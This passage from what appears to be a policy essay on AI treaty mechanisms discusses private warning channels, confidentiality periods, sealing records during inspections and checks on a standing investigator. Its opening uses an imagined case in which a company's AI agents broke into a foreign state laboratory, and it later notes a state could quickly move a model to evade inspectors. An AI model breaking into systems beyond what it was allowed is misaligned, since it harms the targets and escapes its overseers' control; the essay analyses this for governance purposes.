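The channel could still have helped in the imagined case in which OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese state laboratory in July 2026. If the company had told American officials on 20 July, the day it made the connection, they could have warned Beijing that day. That warning would have been better evidence of an accident than an explanation given after a Chinese accusation, because a government behind a secret attack would hardly draw attention to it. But the attack had begun nine days earlier, so the channel would also have needed a rule requiring companies to report quickly to their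 own governments.

### When the rules conflict

A government will use such a channel more freely if it expects its warnings to stay private. If every warning became public evidence, officials would wait for lawyers to approve the wording. But if all warnings stay secret, other countries cannot tell whether the two powers are reporting accidents or helping each other hide violations. A treaty could keep the first message confidential for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and then require a summary for all members.

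Private clarification conflicts more directly with surprise inspection. Five days of private questions may spare an innocent state a public accusation, but they give a guilty state time to move a model that it could copy in minutes. It would help to let inspectors seal the records on the first day and examine them only if the state's answer was unsatisfactory. An innocent company would lose little, since it could keep working from copies. The sealed records would also protect it if the accuser later claimed that the company had changed its records during the five days.

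An investigator who can act without a vote is also open to abuse, because any member could send the team to inspect harmless warehouses. Heavy penalties for baseless requests would discourage this, but they would also deter small states, which need an investigator most because they have few satellites of their own, and which are more likely to be wrong for the same reason. The investigator could instead reject weak requests after briefly reviewing the evidence, and publish the reasons. A state whose requests were often rejected would lose credibility without paying a fine, and an honest state with a weak case could return with a stronger one.
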